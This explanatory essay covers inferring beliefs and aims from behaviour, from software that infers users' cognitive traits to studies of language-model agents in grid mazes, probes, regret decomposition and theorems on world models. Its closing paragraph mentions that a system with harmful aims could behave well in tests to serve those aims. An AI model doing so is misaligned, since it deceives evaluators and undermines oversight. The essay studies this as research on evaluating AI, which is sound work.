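The people in these studies were often alike. The toolbar's twelve users were aged 23 to 33, and ten of them were men. The five people who let a program observe their screens all had university degrees and either knew the researchers or knew someone who did. Good average results in such groups are weak evidence of how well the systems would work for older people, people with disabilities or people with less computer experience.

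Even within a study, an average can hide large differences between users. One adapted version of Coco had an F1 score of 0.81 for a simulated user eager for help and 0.21 for a more reserved one. Adaptation brought no improvement for a simulated user who wanted to learn and preferred help only when stuck.

Measures of effort are especially likely to mislead across groups. Someone may speak slowly or ask the assessor to repeat a question because of poor hearing, an unfamiliar dialect or a wish to be careful. The shopping model adjusts for the number of moves, but not for these causes. Kang and colleagues do not report accuracy separately by education, hearing or language background, so their results don't show whether healthy people in some groups are more likely to be flagged.

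### Consent to an inference

Unlike someone taking a cognitive screening test, someone who opens a menu does not expect the software to estimate their memory. The software may need to record the click to work, so the person can agree to the recording without realising what it could reveal. Consent to data collection is therefore not enough, because the person also needs to know which traits the software will infer and what will happen as a result.

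Shao and colleagues say that systems like Coco must get users' explicit, informed consent, let them withdraw it, and clearly disclose what the system observes and keeps. They also recommend letting users inspect, correct or reset what the system has learned. Coco processes screen images on the user's own device, which limits who can see them. But the user still may not have wanted the inference made, and an employer who controlled the device could still use it for surveillance.

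After the screen study, one participant confirmed a statement that they were struggling to fix bugs, and another confirmed that they were unhappy at work. One person found a statement about stress validating, while another found the statements judgemental. A third would have hidden any statements about ability, even true ones. Some forgot that the system was running, so people who consent at the start may not be aware that it is running days later. Emails also contain information about friends who never agreed to take part.

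An inference can be harder to correct when it concerns a mental limit. A user can easily say whether they are planning a trip, but someone with a failing memory may not know how much they forget. Neither their disagreement nor the software's confidence shows whether the estimate is right. An independent test could help, if the person wants one.

How the system stores what it has learned also affects whether a user can withdraw consent to one inference and keep the rest. Coco can learn by rewriting a list of plain-language rules or by adjusting numerical weights in its network. A user could read a rule and delete it, but could not tell from the weights what the system had inferred.

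## Reading the beliefs and aims of AI agents from their behaviour

An AI agent is in some ways easier to study than a person. An observer can run the agent a hundred times from the same starting point, each time without any memory of its earlier runs, and count how often it takes each action. The observer can also place it in settings designed to distinguish between rival explanations of its behaviour, and record its activations, the numbers its neural network computes to produce each action.

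An AI agent does not necessarily decide by planning over beliefs. In many current agents, a program describes the situation in text to a language model, which writes out some reasoning and then names an action. Developers train such models first to continue text and then to produce responses that score well. The model might choose an action by keeping track of the situation and comparing outcomes, or by following habits from its training text. A POMDP fitted to its actions will return estimates of beliefs and rewards in either case.

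### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The model was given the whole grid as text, which removed memory and exploration from the problem. The researchers also chose full visibility because the language models they had tried in partly hidden grids, including leading ones, did badly and often retraced their steps. With partly hidden grids, they could not have told whether the agent lacked the aim or the ability. Because the grid is fully visible, the task is an ordinary decision process rather than a POMDP, and any uncertainty about the state arises inside the agent or in the measurement.

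The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The agent chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. An agent that merely favoured one direction would probably have done worse on some of these versions.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In those grids, 97.2 per cent of its moves were efficient, and 75 per cent of the inefficient ones were towards the key. In a third grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, which the agent picked up in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest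 that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training text. An observer who fitted rewards to these runs would probably conclude that the agent values keys, but could not tell from the runs alone whether it wants the key or goes to keys out of habit.

The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads a property of the situation from the agent's activations. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right for about 75 per cent of squares before the agent had reasoned and 60 per cent afterwards. The resulting maps were blurred, with several squares near the true goal marked as the goal.

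Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the agent's moves made sense on its decoded map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were the best available on that map, compared with 86.9 per cent on the true grid. The true grid therefore explains the moves better overall, but the decoded map is more useful for explaining mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs about the grid and not from the lack of a goal.

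Some of those matches must be due to chance. In open space, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so even a wrong map will make many mistakes look sensible. The match was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in full mazes, as we would expect if chance played a part. Comparing each mistake with a map decoded from a different grid would show how much of the 57.9 per cent is due to chance.

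Another network predicted the agent's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the agent reasoned, and 66.5 per cent using those from afterwards. The earlier activations worked better for predicting the next five moves together, with all five right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. As the agent reasons, its activations seem to hold less information about the grid and more about what it is about to do.

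### Splitting regret in two

An agent may make a bad move because it is mistaken about its situation, because it wants the wrong thing, or because it fails to act on what it knows and wants. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes in the same model. It uses a single 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open give 142 possible states. The data cover 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. The paper compares the action the model took after reasoning with the one it gave when made to answer at once.

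They estimated beliefs with probes, which give a probability q(s) for each state. They estimated values with a short-sighted form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent applies the soft choice rule to the states its moves lead to and looks no further ahead. T(s, a) is the state that follows action *a*, and g(T(s, a)) is the value of that state, computed from the model's activations. They set the inverse temperature to 1 and chose the g that made the agent's actions most probable.

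With both estimates, they could calculate how much value an action gives up, on average over the states the agent might be in, compared with the best action in each state. This is the expected regret, and it splits into two parts:

regret = R + I

R = maxₐ′ Σₛ q(s) g(T(s, a′)) − Σₛ q(s) g(T(s, a))

I = Σₛ q(s) maxₐ′ g(T(s, a′)) − maxₐ′ Σₛ q(s) g(T(s, a′))

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its belief. I is the value of perfect information, which the agent loses even when it takes that action, because it does not know the state.

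Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.7 to a state in which moving left is worth 1 and moving right 0, and 0.3 to a state in which these values are reversed. The agent moves right, which gets 0.3 on average. With full knowledge it could always get 1, so its regret is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Moving left would have got 0.7 on average, so the belief-action gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the value of perfect information is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

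| Average over all 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by 43 per cent after reasoning. It also fell in the decisions where every probe was correct, and at every inverse temperature tested. The decoded beliefs, however, became vaguer. In states the probes had not trained on, they gave the agent's exact location 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs sharper.

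### How far to trust the gap

The accuracy of the gap depends on how well the value model captures the agent's values. In states left out of the fit, the model predicted only 45.2 per cent of the actions the agent chose after reasoning and 29.2 per cent of those it chose before reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. When the model ranks the agent's chosen move below another, the difference counts towards the gap, even if the agent was following values that the model failed to capture.

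Simply assuming that the agent wants to reach the goal seems to predict its moves better than the fitted values do. In a related set of runs, Okcu and colleagues stopped the agent at many points in its reasoning and asked for a move, and 76.7 per cent of those moves lay on a shortest route. However, the comparison favours the simpler assumption, because a move along any of several equally short routes counts as correct.

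The researchers also fitted one value model to the actions before reasoning and another to the actions afterwards, so the two may not measure value on the same scale. A value model that fits better tends to rank the agent's own actions higher, which shrinks the gap. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from the better fit rather than from a change in the agent.

Less certain beliefs can have the same effect. If the agent in the example above gave each state a probability of 0.5, both moves would be worth 0.5, the gap would be zero and the value of perfect information would be 0.5. A probe that became worse at decoding the agent's position could thus lower the gap and raise the value of information, as happened here. The agent could see the whole grid throughout, so the added uncertainty may come from the probe rather than the agent. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that probes show what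 one can decode and do not give direct access to beliefs, and that the inferred values are not the model's true value function.

A control experiment on a separate set of four-room grids gave a clearer result. The same kind of value model, using the same activations, reached 45.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the agent's own actions and 96.0 per cent when trained on the best moves. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the moves almost perfectly, but the agent's choices do not follow that ranking closely. Either the agent fails to use this information, or it chooses by a rule that cannot be expressed as a value for the next state.

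### What changes the agent's choice

Some of the evidence does not depend on inferred values. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. The researchers asked in a separate run, so the answers may draw on information the agent did not use when it moved. But the correct answers rule out the simplest explanation, that the model could not read the grid.

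Okcu and colleagues also traced how decisions form, in 95 runs with 1,276 decisions. They cut off the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a move each time. In the typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and the model continued for another 524 tokens (words or parts of words). The move changed six times on average before it settled. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the model's six answers about the grid switched between correct and incorrect only 14 times. The answers should have changed along with the moves if changing beliefs drove those changes. But a probability can shift without changing the most likely answer, so beliefs may still play some part.

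An observer can edit an AI agent's reasoning to test how it affects the agent's choices. When the researchers gave the model the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, it assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the grid. Adding a sentence that called the model's second-favourite move correct always changed its choice when it was less than 70 per cent sure, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time when it was at least 95 per cent sure.

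Edits to the activations did far less. The researchers could read how decided the model was from one place in the network, but pushing the activations there towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a push in a random direction. Replacing the whole stretch of activations with one from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases. Arghal and colleagues could likewise change the agent's moves only by editing every layer of the network at once. An observer who can read a "belief" from activations therefore still has to show that the agent's choices depend on it.

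### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested models' beliefs through their answers rather than their activations. If a language model has a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, that one number should explain its probability estimate, its decision about testing the patient and the bets it would accept. They asked nine models for 16 such answers on each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

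In their statistical model, each case has a hidden belief z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision *j*,

logit P(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) and βⱼ must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model says yes half the time when logit(z) = −αⱼ ÷ βⱼ, which gives its decision threshold. If βⱼ is 2 and the threshold is one third, for example, a belief of 0.5 leads to "yes" 80 per cent of the time and a belief of 0.2 leads to it 20 per cent of the time. These restrictions are essential, because a single number could encode any set of answers at all if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough.

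Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. Their score was the fraction of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing a more flexible link between z and the answers, brought no detectable improvement.

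They also tested whether the statistical model could predict answers to kinds of question it had not been fitted to. They put the same choice to each language model in three ways: they told it to say yes if the probability was above one third, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet of 1 point to win 2. Someone who maximises expected value would give the same answer to all three. For the most capable language models, the statistical model fitted to answers under two of these framings accurately predicted answers under the third, even in a new subject area. Weaker language models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes under an equivalent instruction, although a single underlying belief still explained part of their behaviour.

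This design avoids much of the confusion between beliefs and rewards, because the instructions state the stakes and the model's own probability estimates fix the scale of z. But it reveals little about the models' aims. Because coherence increased with capability, results from a small model such as gpt-oss-20b may also be weak evidence about the strongest ones.

The study also bears on whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to a particular run. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about the same case several times, then asked for several probability estimates after each start. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. The belief therefore belongs partly to the model and partly to the run, so an observer who pools many runs may be averaging over agents with different beliefs.

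### Extracting a model of the world from a policy

These experiments test particular systems for beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent, whatever its design, must have learned how its world works if it can achieve enough different goals.

The proof gives a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a certain button opens a door. The observer gives a robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm first, and then the door must open at most six times in the next ten presses, or it can raise its right arm first, and then the door must open more than six times. The robot can influence the door only by pressing the button, so it should pick the more likely result. If each press opens the door with probability 0.7, "more than six" has a probability of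 0.65, and a competent robot raises its right arm. When the observer changes six to seven, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, and the robot raises its left arm. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door's true probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Goals with more presses would narrow the range.

For goals with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, the error in each estimated transition probability P is at most

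√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where the agent achieves every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals with 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that does only 10 per cent as well as possible gives the same precision if its goals have 901 sub-goals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which is perfect at goals about the very next step, and at nothing else, need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

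The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed transition probabilities, which the agent fully observes and in which it can get from any state to any other. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the procedure still recovered an accurate model from agents that broke the competence condition by failing some goals completely, as long as they did well on average.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they only partly observe (POMDPs). An agent that acts partly at random has to do more than half as well as possible, because one that did only half as well could raise each arm half the time and reveal nothing. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals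 refer to the true states, and with no time limit, the agent can wander at random after its first move and still meet them about as well as any agent could. It only has to know which of the two results is more likely. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it would not need to know the underlying world at all. The theorem therefore does not show that a capable agent in a POMDP keeps track of a belief about its present state.

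The procedure recovers how the world works, within some error, but not necessarily how the agent believes it works. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model if the observer assumed that the agent does well according to that model. They also stress that finding a world model in the policy does not show that the agent uses it to plan.

### Choices that behaviour leaves open

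Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, reach a less encouraging result about new settings. They assume an agent that maximises the expected value of a known measure of success according to its own causal model, a model of which things in the world affect which others. They also assume the agent correctly predicts the results of each of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it. They ask what it will do when something else in the world changes.

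Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. The observer sees only a blood pressure reading, which is 1 or 0, and whether the treatment works. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that sets everyone's reading to 1. The table shows two causal models the AI might have, with a tick where the treatment works.

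| Patient type | Usual reading | Usual result, treatment 0 | Usual result, treatment 1 | With second drug, model A, treatment 0 | With second drug, model A, treatment 1 | With second drug, model B, treatment 0 | With second drug, model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| 2 | 0 | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| 3 | 0 | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 4 | 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
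| 5 | 0 | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Success rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models give the same results for patients who take only the treatment, so an AI with either model would choose treatment 1 for them, and we couldn't tell which model it had however long we watched. If patients also took the second drug, an AI with model A would still choose treatment 1, but an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0.

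The observer can still work out limits on the advantage that the AI believes treatment 1 has over treatment 0. Types 1 and 4 have a reading of 1 anyway, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Among these patients, treatment 1 works for one more type than treatment 0, a lead of 0.2 over the whole population. For the remaining 60 per cent, the AI could believe anything, from treatment 1 always working and treatment 0 never working to the reverse. The believed advantage must therefore lie between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If only 10 per cent of patients had a reading of 0, the observer could rule out treatment 0 with the same lead of 0.2.

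Bellot and colleagues prove that such limits are the tightest possible under their assumptions. Watching the agent in several settings can narrow them. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer can rule out nothing. The limits widen if the agent's predictions are only roughly right or if it pursues something that only resembles the measured success. A modest allowance for wrong predictions moves the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 from −0.4 to −0.55.

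Some beliefs cannot be inferred from anything an agent does. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair in the agent's own view if the agent expects that the same person would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with an agent that considers its decisions perfectly fair, and also with one that considers them far from fair.

### Why both results can hold

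An observer can extract a model of the world from an agent's policy and still be unable to predict what the agent will do when the world changes. These two results are compatible because they rest on different evidence and answer different questions. Richens and colleagues let the observer give the agent many goals in one world, and recover the effects of the agent's own actions in that world. Bellot and colleagues consider one measure of success and ask how the agent will behave after an outside change that was not among its actions.

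In the medical example, an observer could recover the effects of both treatments perfectly and still not know whether the AI has model A or model B, because those effects are the same in both models. The models differ in how blood pressure itself affects the patient. If giving the second drug were one of the AI's own actions, and the AI were good at achieving goals that involved it, the observer could question the AI about the drug just as the robot's owner asked about the button.

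Richens and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Transition probabilities usually don't show which of two features of a state causes the other. An agent can pursue new goals in a familiar world without knowing this, but it has to know it to cope with changes in the world. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that adapts well to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Good performance on many tasks in one setting is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do in another, and developers can learn more from tests in deliberately altered settings.

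### Whether language models have beliefs and aims

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to finding beliefs and aims. Much of the case in favour draws on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) illustrates the view by comparing a falling apple with a person buying coffee. Gravity explains the apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it better predicts what the apple would do in other circumstances. Explaining the coffee purchase in terms of the person's cells would be far more complicated than saying they wanted coffee, without being much more accurate.

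By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's results count in favour of attributing beliefs to the most capable models, because a single number per case predicted many kinds of answer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further, arguing that language agents have beliefs and desires on every workable theory of this kind and on every workable theory that defines these states by how a system is disposed to act.

One objection is that this standard is too easy to meet, since even a thermometer behaves as if it had beliefs about the temperature. The usual reply, which *AI Wellbeing* attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that talk of beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a piece of engineering would. That reply rules out thermometers, but whether it rules out language models is debatable. A short program that computed one risk score for each patient and compared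 it with each threshold would pass Smolin and Wilder's test perfectly, yet few people would say that it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require more than successful prediction. They ask whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence for representation strong. One example is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which has far too many possible games to memorise. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. They find the evidence for stable dispositions suggestive but not decisive, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough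 for goals to be the best explanation of them.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Measures based on behaviour depend on how the researcher defines goals and agents, and probes depend on how the researcher interprets internal states. The studies above give this argument some support. Okcu and colleagues had to assume that the agent looks one step ahead, and Arghal and colleagues chose which labels their probe could give a square. Richens and colleagues add that one can fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

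But a measurement that depends on assumptions can still be shown to be wrong. Smolin and Wilder's model, for example, predicted poorly for the weaker language models. If an attributed belief predicts answers to new kinds of question in a new subject, the observer has learned something about the system, even if they don't call it a belief. Okcu and colleagues use words like "belief" in this limited sense and warn against reading them as evidence of human-like thought or experience.

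So far the evidence for beliefs is better than the evidence for aims. In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the aim in the instructions. When Okcu and colleagues inferred values from actions, those values predicted fewer than half of the actions. The clearest sign of a preference that wasn't in the instructions was the agent's attraction to useless keys, but that could be a habit. The difference matters for safety because deception means misleading someone knowingly and for a purpose. An observer who can establish what a model believes can show that a statement contradicts that belief, but needs evidence about the model's aims to tell a deceptive answer from a careless one. Arghal and colleagues warn that this evidence may be hard to get from behaviour, since a system with harmful aims could behave well in a test whenever doing so served those aims.
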